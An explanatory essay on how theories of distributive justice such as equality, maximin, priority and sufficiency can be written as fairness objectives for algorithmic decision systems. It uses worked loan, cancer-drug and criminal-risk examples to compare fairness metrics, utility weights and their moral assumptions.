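# Turning moral theories of fairness into objectives for AI systems, and explaining the choice

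## What it means to turn a theory of justice into a fairness objective

Distributive justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy that asks how people should share benefits and burdens. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies face a version of that question when they decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a training place, and many now leave part of the decision to a statistical model. Because a model works on numbers, anyone who wants its decisions to be just has to write down a fairness objective, which is a formula stating what the system must satisfy or maximize to count as fair. Much of the moral choice is made in writing this formula, because a principle such as "everyone should have enough" doesn't specify what people should have enough of or how much is enough.

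### How a decision system works

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that receives more mortgage applications than its staff can examine. The bank's records of past borrowers contain features, which are facts about each person (age group, education level, income category, marital status), and a true label, Y, which is the outcome the bank wants to predict. Y is 1 if the borrower repaid on time and 0 if not. A learning algorithm uses these records to find a rule, called the model, that predicts the label from the features. The bank then applies the model to new applicants, whose labels are not yet known. The prediction is often a score between 0 and 1, which the bank turns into a yes or a no by setting a threshold. The applicant is called the decision subject, the person the system makes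 a decision about.

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) stress in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* that prediction and decision are separate steps. Their example is an employment agency that predicts which jobseekers will still be out of work in six months. The agency could give its training places to the people with the worst prospects, or to the people most likely to make good use of them. The same prediction can be used with either rule, and it doesn't determine which rule is just. A "positive" prediction also isn't always good for the person concerned. It brings a mortgage applicant closer to a house, but a defendant may stay in jail because a court's software marks them as likely to reoffend.

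### The main theories

Most theories of distributive justice start from the moral equality of all people but disagree about what follows from it. Egalitarianism is the view that justice requires equality in some respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes its strict form as the view that everyone should have the same level of material goods and services. A familiar problem with strict egalitarianism is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. If one person has 1 unit and another has 10, a strict egalitarian has a reason to prefer a world in which both have 1.

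John Rawls allowed inequalities that most benefit the least advantaged. The matching decision rule is maximin, which means choosing the option under which the worst-off do best. Prioritarians hold that a benefit counts for more the worse off its receiver is. They would let the second person keep the 10 units, but would give any spare unit to the first. Sufficientarians hold that everyone should have enough, and that inequality above that threshold is not a concern of justice.

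In other theories, whether a distribution is just depends on how people came to have what they have. Luck egalitarians regard inequalities as unjust when they come from luck and acceptable when they come from people's own choices. Desert theorists hold that people should get what they deserve based on their effort, contribution, sacrifice or some other fact about them, called the desert base. Equality of opportunity concerns access to desirable positions. The formal version requires that positions be open to all applicants and go to the best qualified. Rawls's "fair" version also requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever family they were born into.

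Utilitarians care about total utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) illustrates this with a society in which Anna has 1 point of utility and Bob has 100. A utilitarian prefers it to one in which each has 20, because 101 is more than 40. Libertarians reject any required pattern of distribution and accept whatever results from voluntary dealings with legitimately held property. Relational egalitarians want a society without hierarchy or domination, which no one can divide into shares.

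### Four metrics on one set of loans

Computer scientists usually test a system for fairness by computing a group fairness metric, which is a number, such as an approval rate or an error rate, that they compare between social groups. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 60 applicants in group A would repay, compared with 30 in group B. In both groups, the bank's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of the people who would default.

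| | Would repay | Would default | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, applicants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Group A, approved | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Group B, applicants | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Group B, approved | 24 | 14 | 38 |

Write D = 1 for an approval, and read P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) as "the probability of approval for a member of group A who would repay". The four metrics that matter most, as Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, define them, come out like this:

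- Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires equal approval rates: P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B). The rates are 56% and 38%, so it fails.
- Equality of opportunity, in the technical sense, requires equal true positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B). Both are 80%, so it holds.
- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank approves. That share is 20% in both groups, so equalised odds holds too.
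- Predictive parity requires that approved applicants be equally likely to repay: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B). In group A 48 of 56 repay (86%), in group B 24 of 38 (63%), so it fails.

A creditworthy member of group B has the same chance of a loan as a creditworthy member of group A, yet group B gets 18 fewer loans, and its loans default at a much higher rate. These gaps result from the difference in base rates, the share of each group that would repay, and not from a miscalculation. With base rates this far apart, no model that does better than guessing can meet all four requirements at once.

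Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds and the technical version of equality of opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they were dissatisfied with statistical parity. They object that a bank can satisfy parity even if it selects carelessly in one group. The bank could keep choosing carefully in group A and pick 56 people from group B by lottery. Approval rates would match, but about 39 of those 56 borrowers would default. They also object that parity rules out even perfect prediction. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would approve 60 people in group A and 30 in group B, which they think can hardly be called discrimination. Whether they are right depends partly on why so few people in group B would repay, which none of the four metrics measures.

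The example also assumes that the bank knows whether the people it turned away would have repaid, which real lenders never learn. Statistical parity doesn't require true labels. Bargh and colleagues link this practical advantage to its place in many legal and professional frameworks, which suggests that institutions choose an idea of fairness partly for convenience.

### Constraints and goals

A metric only measures. It becomes an objective when somebody requires a certain result, and the requirement can take two forms.

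A constraint is a condition that the system either meets or fails, such as "the gap in approval rates must be zero." A looser version requires the lower approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) traces this version to the four-fifths rule in US discrimination law. The bank above fails this version too, since 38 divided by 56 is 0.68. A goal is a quantity to make as large or as small as possible.

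Early work treated fairness as a constraint on the pursuit of another goal. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues maximise the usefulness of decisions to the institution, subject to the constraint that it treat similar individuals similarly. In a separate paper, Hardt and colleagues minimise the expected cost of wrong predictions, subject to equalised odds. Equality and sufficiency work easily enough as constraints. Maximin and prioritarianism fit less well, because each requires doing as much as possible for certain people. A bank that took either as its only goal would disregard its own solvency unless someone added it to the objective. Baumann and colleagues make maximin usable as a constraint by turning it into a pass-or-fail test. A decision rule passes if no other available rule would give the worst-off group a higher expected utility, where utility measures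 how good or bad a decision and its consequences are for the decision subject.

### Two kinds of explanation

A fairness objective states what a system is meant to do, and the people it affects need some way to check whether the system does it. Explainable AI refers to methods that give people reasons or details that make a model's workings or decisions understandable.

Feature attribution measures how much each input contributed to a prediction. A common technique uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score changes when a given feature is added. If the average applicant scores 0.50 and a particular applicant scores 0.35, the attribution might be +0.05 for education and −0.20 for income. Attributions can reveal biases that group metrics miss. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches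 to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model may favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so the biases cancel and the approval rates look fair.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, such as "with 5,000 more in annual income, you would have got the loan." It describes a change that would have been enough, without giving any weights. Anyone who thinks that choice and luck matter to justice would naturally ask whether the applicant could ever have made that change.

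### How the question arose

Fairness metrics came before the moral theory. A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending, made the gap between them hard to ignore. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Other researchers found that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both findings were correct, so more statistics could not settle the dispute over which measure ought to matter.

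*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) draws on political philosophy and finds that the usual accounts of discrimination fit predictive models poorly. If discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's contempt or animosity, then a model cannot discriminate, although the people who build it can. If it is wrong because it judges individuals by generalisations, then every predictive model is objectionable, since each gives the same answer for any two people with the same features. The same objection would apply to almost any selection procedure. For example, an employer who uses a test generalises from test scores to later work. Binns concludes that egalitarian ideas are a better basis for what computer scientists mean by fairness.

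Egalitarians disagree about what people should have equal amounts of, such as money, welfare or real ability to do things. The right standard may also change with the setting, as the philosopher Michael Walzer argued. A qualifying test seems fair for a job but outrageous for a vote. Equality of opportunity might therefore suit hiring, while airport security might call for equal search rates across groups even where their base rates differ. It may also matter whether a disadvantage results from luck or choice. COMPAS did not use race, but it did use facts such as crime in a person's family or neighbourhood, which people mostly do not choose. Even chosen disadvantages can deserve compensation, as when someone gives up paid work to care for a relative.

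Binns adds that whether it is fair to act on an unequal base rate depends partly on the history behind it, and that some complaints, such as those about how language software represents women, are not about how benefits or burdens are distributed. The survey's most practical warning is that the records a model learns from often lack the information these theories require, such as a person's circumstances, responsibility and life history.

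Later papers tried to make the connection exact. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2018) borrowed an approach from economics that divides the influences on a person's outcome into "circumstance", for which nobody should hold the person accountable, and "effort", which covers everything that can justify inequality. Several metrics are then special cases of equality of opportunity. For instance, equalised odds matches Rawls's version if everyone with the same true label is equally accountable for it. Among borrowers who default, this means holding someone who lost a job as accountable as someone who was careless.

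Kuppler and colleagues called the connection between metrics and theories weak. They argue that error-rate metrics wrongly apply equality of opportunity to prediction errors, since nobody has a better claim than anyone else to a correct prediction. They found no metric for desert, sufficiency or priority. Researchers also disagree about the matches that do exist. Heidari and colleagues class statistical parity as Rawlsian, Kuppler and colleagues as luck egalitarian, and other authors as plain egalitarian, so the formula alone isn't enough to identify the theory behind it. Kuppler and colleagues would keep the predictions accurate and apply moral principles in the rule that turns predictions into decisions.

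Baumann and colleagues kept the group metrics and asked what a person must believe to endorse one. Someone who demands equality of opportunity between men and women in lending assumes that a loan benefits everyone equally, that only people who would repay have a claim to one, and that equal rates are worth having even if they leave both groups worse off. All of these assumptions can be disputed. For example, someone who cannot repay may still gain from a loan, or may be ruined by it. Once the assumptions are explicit, a designer can change them one at a time, and can replace equality with maximin, priority or sufficiency.

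The work of translation that grew out of these papers runs roughly in this order:

1. State what the system distributes, among whom, and who has a claim to it.
2. Write the theory as a formula, beginning with equality, priority and sufficiency, then equality of opportunity, then desert.
3. Check what the formula leaves out of the theory.
4. Train the model to the objective and find where it conflicts with other objectives.
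5. Explain the decisions so that people can check which theory the system follows.
6. Settle whether users may choose the ethical framework for themselves.
7. Find out what people choose when researchers ask them.
8. Work out which theories can become formulas at all, and how much that settles.

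## Stating what is distributed, among whom, and who has a claim to it

Before anyone can write a fairness formula, they have to answer four questions, which Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Unification, Extension, and Interpretation of Group Fairness Metrics for ML-Based Decision-Making*, put in plain terms. What does the system distribute? Between which groups? Which people in those groups have an equal claim to it? And what would a just distribution look like? The answers have technical names:

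- The utility of the decision subject is what the system distributes, whether that is a benefit or a harm.
- The relevant groups are the ones whose average utility the designer compares, such as men and women.
- The claim differentiator is the feature, such as need or merit, that marks who has an equal moral claim to the benefit.
- The pattern of justice is the shape a just distribution must have, for example equal shares or enough for everyone.

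A designer who takes a ready-made metric from a software library has answered all four, perhaps without noticing.

### Putting numbers on a decision

If the decision and the true label are both yes-or-no, four things can happen to a loan applicant, and Baumann and colleagues give each one a weight. Write d = 1 if the bank approves the loan and y = 1 if the applicant would repay it. The applicant's utility is

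u = w₁₁·d·y + w₁₀·d·(1 − y) + w₀₁·(1 − d)·y + w₀₀·(1 − d)·(1 − y)

The first digit of each weight stands for the decision and the second for the label. For any one applicant three of the four terms are zero, so the formula just picks out the weight that applies:

- w₁₁ is the value of getting a loan and repaying it.
- w₁₀ is the value of getting a loan and defaulting on it.
- w₀₁ is the value of a refusal to someone who would have repaid.
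- w₀₀ is the value of a refusal to someone who would have defaulted.

A positive weight is a benefit and a negative one is a harm. If the aim is equality between groups, the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to all four weights, or multiplying them by the same factor, keeps an equal distribution equal. The designer can therefore set a refusal to 0 and a repaid loan to 1, which leaves only the other weights to debate.

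The argument about w₁₀ matters a great deal. The bank in the earlier example approved 48 repayers and 8 defaulters out of 100 applicants in group A, and 24 repayers and 14 defaulters out of 100 in group B. With both kinds of refusal at 0 and a repaid loan at 1, the average utilities are:

| Value of a loan that ends in default (w₁₀) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
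| −2 | 0.32 | −0.04 |

The decisions are the same in every row. In the first row, the averages are the approval rates. In the last row, the average member of group B would be better off if the bank stopped lending to the group. A bank that gets this weight wrong won't see the mistake in its approval rates. It would have to find out what happened to borrowers after they defaulted.

### The standard metrics as special cases

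Suppose that an approval is worth the same to everyone, and so is a refusal. Then w₁₁ = w₁₀ (call this value w₁) and w₀₁ = w₀₀ (call it w₀). A group's expected utility becomes w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × its approval rate, so two groups have equal expected utility exactly when their approval rates match, which is the definition of statistical parity.

The other metrics come from comparing only some of the people in each group. Among applicants who would repay, expected utility is w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁) × the true positive rate, and requiring this to be equal across groups gives equality of opportunity. Among approved applicants, the decision is the same for everyone, so expected utility depends only on the share who repay, and requiring it to be equal across groups gives predictive parity.

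The table below follows Baumann and colleagues, who prove each match. In every row, the pattern of justice is equality and the weights are the same for both groups. D is the decision and Y is the true label.

| Metric | Claim differentiator | Condition on the weights | What its supporter must believe about loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | None | w₁₁ = w₁₀ ≠ w₀₁ = w₀₀ | Everyone has an equal claim, and a loan is worth as much to a defaulter as to a repayer |
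| Conditional statistical parity | A "legitimate" feature, such as income | w₁₁ = w₁₀ ≠ w₀₁ = w₀₀ | People with the same income have an equal claim, whatever explains their income |
| Equality of opportunity | Y, looking only at Y = 1 | w₁₁ ≠ w₀₁ | Only people who would repay have a claim |
| False positive rate parity | Y, looking only at Y = 0 | w₁₀ ≠ w₀₀ | Only the treatment of would-be defaulters raises a question of fairness |
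| Equalised odds | Y, both values | w₁₁ ≠ w₀₁ and w₁₀ ≠ w₀₀ | Repayers have equal claims with one another, and so do defaulters |
| Predictive parity | D, looking only at D = 1 | w₁₁ ≠ w₁₀ | The benefit is being able to repay, and everyone the bank approved has an equal claim to it |
| Sufficiency (unrelated to sufficientarianism) | D, both values | w₁₁ ≠ w₁₀ and w₀₁ ≠ w₀₀ | The same, and likewise for everyone the bank refused |

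The last two rows are hard to accept as moral claims about borrowers. Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, say that sufficiency is appropriate when the label itself produces the benefit and everyone who got the same decision equally deserves it. In lending, the borrower's claim would then come from the bank's own decision, which is what is being examined. Predictive parity has an obvious benefit for the lender, since it makes an approval equally safe in both groups, but that doesn't explain what borrowers are owed.

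Using the same weights for both groups is also an assumption. If other lenders routinely turn group B away, a loan from this bank may be worth more to people in that group.

### What equality of opportunity assumes about defaulters

When the comparison covers only people who would repay, w₁₀ and w₀₀ drop out of the calculation, so outcomes for defaulters cannot affect the result. Suppose the bank keeps approving 80% of repayers in both groups but approves 42 would-be defaulters in group B instead of 14. Equality of opportunity still holds exactly. If a default harms a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps one, group B's average utility falls from 0.10 to −0.18. The change violates equalised odds, because the bank now approves 60% of would-be defaulters in group B and 20% in the other group.

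A person with no claim to a loan can still have a complaint about being ruined by one, so even if defaulters have no such claim, that may not be reason enough to leave them out. Another possible reason is that the decision makes no difference to defaulters, so that w₁₀ = w₀₀. Baumann and Heitz point out that equal false positive rates would then be superfluous, but few people would say that serious debt makes no difference to a borrower. They also accept that if a loan harms those who cannot repay it, fairness may require distributing that harm equally, and equality of opportunity would then be the wrong metric. Equality of opportunity seems best suited to loans where default does the borrower little harm.

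### A cancer drug that can do harm

Baumann and colleagues use a hypothetical hospital with an expensive new cancer drug to show what the four questions can change. For each patient, a model estimates the probability p that the patient would have no side effects (Y = 1). Because of the cost, the hospital treats only patients with p above 0.5. The clinical trials did not recruit a representative mix of people, so patients from a minority group tend to have a lower p, and the hospital treats fewer of them.

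A designer choosing among the standard metrics might well pick statistical parity, since everyone seems equally deserving of the drug. The four questions lead somewhere else. The groups are the minority and the majority, and there is still no claim differentiator, but the utilities are different. The example measures them in disability-adjusted life years, where −1 is the loss of one year of full health:

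| | Would have side effects | Would have none |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Treated | −0.8 | 0 |

Treatment changes a patient's utility from −0.4 to 0 if there are no side effects, and from −0.4 to −0.8 if there are. (The 2023 paper misprints the first change as −0.4 to −0.8; Baumann corrects this in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025).) Nobody knows in advance which patients will have side effects, so the expected utility of treatment is p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−0.8). This is at least as good as −0.4 only if p is at least 0.5.

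The hospital already treats everyone above that line. To equalise treatment rates, it has to treat minority patients whom the drug will probably harm, withhold the drug from majority patients whom it would probably help, or do some of both. Suppose each group has 100 patients, p is either 0.8 or 0.3 for each patient, and it is 0.8 for 60 majority patients and 30 minority patients.

| Rule | Treated, majority | Treated, minority | Average utility, majority | Average utility, minority |
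|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if p is above 0.5 | 60 | 30 | −0.256 | −0.328 |
| Parity at 45 each | 45 | 45 | −0.292 | −0.352 |
| Parity at 60 each | 60 | 60 | −0.256 | −0.376 |

Parity at 45 makes both groups worse off, which is levelling down. Parity at 60 leaves the majority unchanged and harms the minority, the group the metric was supposed to protect. Baumann and colleagues instead choose maximin as the pattern of justice. Maximin supports the hospital's original rule here, because no other rule gives the minority a higher average.

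The result depends heavily on the harm assigned to side effects. If that harm is 0.5 instead of 0.8, treatment is worth having from p = 0.2 upwards, and parity at 60 would help the minority. The hospital's threshold and the patients' break-even point are equal only because the example sets them that way. Maximin also doesn't make the trials more representative, and no rule for distributing the drug could.

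### Resources, welfare or capabilities

Lending, hiring and job training lack the ready-made scale for harm that medicine has, and philosophers have long disagreed about what a theory of justice should measure. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) distinguishes the measure, which is the type of benefit, from the rule for distributing it, and argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to the measure.

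Rawls measured resources, which are things people can possess or use, including rights and opportunities as well as income. Welfarists measure happiness or the satisfaction of preferences. Amartya Sen and other capability theorists measure what people are actually able to do and be. In a 1979 lecture, Sen objected to Rawls that two people with equal resources may not be equally well off, for example if one has a disability that is expensive to live with. One reply is to give that person more money, but capability theorists answer that money often cannot remove a barrier in the workplace or the stigma attached to a disability.

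Lundgard argues that the usual measures in machine learning have the same weakness. Suppose a jobs website sends employers' screening tests to candidates and makes sure disabled people get their fair share. If the tests don't work with screen readers, the software that reads web pages aloud, a blind candidate who receives a test cannot complete it.

Lundgard's other case is a 2018 project by Hashimoto and colleagues, who applied Rawls's maximin idea to predictive text so that it would work better for speakers of African American English. Some speakers might welcome this, and others might feel stereotyped. The researchers tested their system on anonymous online workers asked to respond as if they spoke the dialect, so we can't tell from the test which reaction is more common. Lundgard presents both cases as plausible harms and doesn't estimate how often they happen.

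Defenders of resources reply that a measure of justice must be public, meaning that anyone can understand and check it. An income or a number of tests easily meets this requirement. Measuring capabilities requires a lot of personal information and may not produce a clear ranking. If one group has better health and another has more freedom of movement, a maximin rule can't be used to determine which is worse off until someone decides how to weigh the two. Welfare can in principle be a single number that reflects a person's circumstances, but outsiders cannot verify it.

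The utility formula leaves much of this open. Baumann and colleagues describe utility as what people have objective reasons to desire, which rules out simply counting pleasure. They also allow separate weights for each group, citing Sen's point that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. For a mortgage, w₁₁ could be lower for wheelchair users if few houses in their price range are accessible. They admit that utility is difficult to define in practice and offer no general method for doing so. If a designer chooses the wrong measure, it may count people as having a benefit they can't use, as with the screening tests. The designer can discover this only by asking people or watching what they do.

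### Choosing the claim and the groups

A claim differentiator determines who can complain about unequal treatment, so it is often the most contentious choice. Baumann and Heitz illustrate it with the COMPAS data on US defendants, where the benefit is release from jail and Y = 1 means the person would reoffend. They argue that people who would reoffend don't deserve release, so the harm to distribute fairly is the detention of people who would not reoffend. This leads to false positive rate parity.

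With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, the model would have detained 35% of the African American defendants who would not reoffend and 21% of the Caucasian defendants who would not. Thresholds of 0.51 for African American defendants and 0.44 for Caucasian defendants brought both figures to 30%, and accuracy fell only from 66.8% to 66.2%. The rates became equal partly because the model would detain more Caucasian defendants who would not reoffend.

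People could also reject the claim differentiator. A judge deciding on bail is considering an offence that has not yet happened, and many would say that nobody can lose a claim to freedom over something they have not done. On that view everyone has an equal claim to release, and the metric is wrong even if the error rates are equal, so a test on the data would not reveal the problem. The objection would come from people whom the comparison leaves out, so a designer has to ask them.

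A poor choice of groups can be harder to notice. Baumann and Heitz want groups that are morally arbitrary, meaning that membership is never in itself a reason to get more or less. Baumann and colleagues add that membership should plausibly be at least a weak cause of the inequality, to avoid correcting for coincidences. The groups still need to be compared when membership is removed from the model's inputs, since other features often reveal it.

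Comparing group averages can miss large differences within a group. A bank that approves half the applicants in each group passes statistical parity even if it approves every man and no woman in group B. Breaking the results down by sex as well would reveal this, but Baumann and colleagues warn that moral judgements about subgroups become harder as the number of subgroups grows.

### Predicting and deciding

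All of this takes the label Y as given, but Kuppler and colleagues think the theory of justice should determine what Y is. They write every distribution rule in the same form: give amount R of a resource to person X if and only if X has attribute Y. The employment agency described earlier could be sufficientarian and give its training places to jobseekers whose resources fall below a threshold. It could be prioritarian and rank people by hardship, or it could reward past contributions to public welfare. None of these attributes is the label the agency predicts, which is whether a jobseeker will still be out of work in six months. The agency could look some of them up without predicting anything.

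Kuppler and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of bias. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the world and the records that describe it, and removing it is part of the prediction task. Societal bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and as it ought to be, and correcting it is part of the decision task. Trying to correct societal bias in the prediction can harm the people it is meant to help. Suppose employers discriminate against women, so that 60 of 100 women but only 40 of 100 men will still be unemployed in six months, and the agency has 100 places for these people. An accurate model flags those 60 women and 40 men. A model that must satisfy statistical parity flags 50 women and 50 men, so at least 10 women who need a place miss out, and at least 10 places go to men who would have found work anyway.

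Accuracy is only useful if the label is the right one. Baumann describes a widely used US system meant to find patients with high medical needs. It predicted their healthcare costs instead, so fewer Black patients received the support they needed. Better cost predictions would not have solved the problem, and to notice it, someone had to compare the scores with how ill the patients were.

The separation also puts a lot of trust in the decision-maker. Kuppler and colleagues have in mind a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker", but a less benevolent one could use the same prediction to deepen an injustice. Austria's public employment service scored jobseekers on their employment potential, and Baumann notes that women, older people and disabled people got lower scores, which reduced their access to support programmes. A prioritarian agency could have used the same scores to offer them more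 support.

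## Writing equality, priority and sufficiency as formulas

A designer who has settled what a system distributes, and who has a claim to it, still has to choose a pattern of justice. Suppose a bank can lend under any of four rules. Its applicants belong to two equal-sized groups, A and B, and everyone has an equal claim. Each rule gives the groups a different pair of average utilities, with group A's listed first:

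| Rule | Total | Gap | Worse-off group gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3) | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| (7, 5) | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| (5.4, 5.2) | 10.6 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Write U_A and U_B for the two groups' expected utilities, U_worse for the lower of them and U_better for the higher. Baumann and colleagues give a formula for each of four patterns, and the utilitarian total is a useful comparison:

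| Pattern | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian total | Make U_A + U_B as large as possible | (10, 3) |
| Strict equality | U_A = U_B | (4, 4) |
| Maximin | Make U_worse as large as possible | (5.4, 5.2) |
| Priority | Make k × U_worse + U_better as large as possible, with k above 1 | Depends on k |
| Sufficiency | U_A ≥ t and U_B ≥ t | Depends on t |

The formulas are short and easy to compute. Choosing the weight k and the threshold t is difficult because the theories include a weight or a threshold but don't give a number for it.

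### How much priority

In the example, priority works out like this:

- If k is below 1.5, the bank should choose (10, 3).
- If k is between 1.5 and 8, it should choose (7, 5).
- If k is above 8, it should choose (5.4, 5.2).

The switching points come from comparing what one group loses with what the other gains. Moving from (10, 3) to (7, 5), group A loses 3 units and group B gains 2, so the move is worthwhile only if a unit for B counts at least 1.5 times as much as a unit for A. Moving on to (5.4, 5.2), A loses 1.6 units and B gains only 0.2, so a unit for B would have to count at least 8 times as much. No value of k leads to (4, 4), since both groups do better under (5.4, 5.2).

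Maximin is the extreme case, in which k is infinite. It requires the bank to take 1.6 units from group A to give group B 0.2, and would still require this if A lost 1,000 units. It also ranks a rule that gives (7, 5) equal to one that gives (8, 5). A common repair, called leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off group.

Someone who finds maximin too demanding and maximizing the total too callous will want a k in between, but philosophers offer little help in choosing it. Derek Parfit gave the best-known statement of prioritarianism in a 1991 lecture. In the printed version, *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) concedes that the view doesn't tell us how much priority to give the worse off, and that we "must simply use our judgement". A bank choosing between a k of 2 and a k of 10 has to make this kind of judgement, because its data can't show which is right.

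Group size matters too. The formula counts the two groups equally, which is harmless when they are the same size. But suppose group B makes up only 10% of applicants and each person counts equally before the bank applies k. The bank should then keep (10, 3) for any k below 13.5, because the losses under (7, 5) fall on nine times as many people as the gains. A designer who writes "k = 2" therefore has to say whether k applies to groups or to people.

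### Two versions of the priority formula

Parfit's prioritarian cares about how badly off people are in absolute terms. Parfit compares the view to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because that person's level is low, whether or not anyone else is better off.

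The formula with k works differently, because it gives the extra weight to whichever group is behind. A group at 5 gets the weight k if the other group is at 7, and a weight of only 1 if the other group is at 3. With two groups, a little algebra turns the formula into

k × U_worse + U_better = ½(k + 1) × total − ½(k − 1) × gap

With k = 3, for instance, the formula equals twice the total minus the gap. So a bank using it will make the same choices as an egalitarian who values a high total and dislikes a gap, even if the bank calls itself prioritarian.

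A version closer to Parfit's idea applies a curve to each utility before adding them up. The curve rises steeply at low levels and flattens at high ones, so a unit counts for more when the person receiving it has little. Kuppler and colleagues describe this as allocations having decreasing marginal moral value. Economists call a formula of this type a social welfare function. If the curve is the logarithm, the bank should choose the rule with the largest product of utilities. The products are 30, 35, 28.1 and 16, so it should choose (7, 5). If the curve is the square root, it should choose (10, 3), which has a sum of 4.89, just above the 4.88 for (7, 5). The bank now has to choose a curve instead of k, which is no easier.

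This version also needs a meaningful zero. If the designer adds 10 to every utility, (10, 3) becomes (20, 13), and the logarithm now favours it over (17, 15) because its product is higher, at 260 against 255. The formula with k gives the same answer as before. Designers who are used to setting a refusal at 0 for convenience may not realise that the choice of zero affects the result when the formula uses a curve. Logarithms are also undefined when utilities are zero or negative, as they were for the patients in the cancer-drug example.

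Both versions assume that utility measures benefit and not money, a distinction Parfit is careful to make. An extra thousand euros usually helps a poor person more than a rich one, and a utilitarian already counts that difference. The prioritarian adds a further weight after the benefits have become comparable, so a designer who puts incomes into the formula will mix up the two reasons for helping the poor. Parfit also warns that the figures in such examples suggest too much precision, since differences in how well off people are may be imprecise. If they are, we should be wary of a choice based on the difference between 4.89 and 4.88.

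### How much is enough

A sufficientarian threshold of 4.5 admits (7, 5) and (5.4, 5.2) and excludes the other two rules. Other thresholds give other answers:

| Threshold t | Rules that pass |
|---|---|
| 3 or less | All four |
| Above 3, up to 4 | (7, 5), (5.4, 5.2) and (4, 4) |
| Above 4, up to 5 | (7, 5) and (5.4, 5.2) |
| Above 5, up to 5.2 | (5.4, 5.2) |
| Above 5.2 | None |

Sufficientarians have proposed ways to set the threshold. Kuppler and colleagues report one proposal that derives it from two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, and a more demanding one based on what people need to take part in society as equals. But it is hard to get from "enough to participate as an equal" to a threshold of 4.5 on a bank's utility scale, and two people who agree on the principle could easily disagree about the number.

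Even with an agreed threshold, the formula often doesn't determine which rule to choose. When several rules pass, the bank needs another principle to choose among them. If it takes the highest total, a threshold of 4.5 leads to (7, 5). When no rule passes, the designer has to decide what counts as coming close. Suppose the threshold is 6. A bank that counts the groups above the threshold would accept either (10, 3) or (7, 5), since each puts one group above it. A bank that adds up the groups' shortfalls would prefer (7, 5), with a shortfall of 1, to (10, 3), with a shortfall of 3.

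*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to argue that equality is sometimes an unattractive goal. Ten people each need five units of a resource, such as food or medicine, to survive, but only forty units exist. If the units are shared equally, everyone gets four and dies, whereas giving five units each to eight people lets those eight survive.

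Several other formulas also have trouble with this case. Measured in units, maximin favours the equal shares that kill everyone, because the smallest share is then four instead of zero. Measured in lives, maximin ranks the two distributions equally, since somebody dies in both. Total shortfall is also tied at ten units, since either ten people are each one unit short or two people are each five units short. Counting the people who have enough gives the answer most people would want. A designer who adopts "sufficiency" and implements it as the smallest total shortfall could miss this difference.

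Egalitarians can reply that we should equalise chances. A lottery for the eight places gives everyone an 80% chance of survival, and Parfit mentions that fairness may require a lottery when a good can't be divided. The lottery satisfies the formula for equality, which compares expected utilities, although two people still die. The case therefore counts more against equal shares of the resource than against equality itself.

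### How much inequality to tolerate

No real system produces exactly equal utilities, so a formula for strict equality has to measure how far a distribution is from equal. Hertweck and colleagues list several such measures, including the difference between the highest and lowest utility, their ratio, the variance, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

Measuring inequality by ratio and by gap can give different results. The philosopher Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, compares a population whose two halves are at 20 and 10 with one whose halves are at 2,000 and 1,000. The ratio is two to one in both, but the gap is 10 in the first and 1,000 in the second. Temkin thinks it hard to deny that the inequality is worse in the second, even though everyone there is much better off. The four-fifths rule uses a ratio, so it treats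 the two populations as equally unequal.

The size of the tolerance also matters. Suppose the bank maximises the total subject to a limit on the gap. With a limit of zero, it has to choose (4, 4). A limit of 0.2 allows (5.4, 5.2), a limit of 2 allows (7, 5), and a limit of 7 allows (10, 3). The tolerance therefore has much the same effect as k, although engineers tend to set it as a technical parameter.

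### What an auditor can check

Hertweck and colleagues call equality and sufficiency "criterion-type" theories, which means that the actual distribution is enough to show whether a system satisfies them. An outside auditor who learns only that the groups ended up at 5.4 and 5.2 can report that they are nearly equal and that both are above 4.5.

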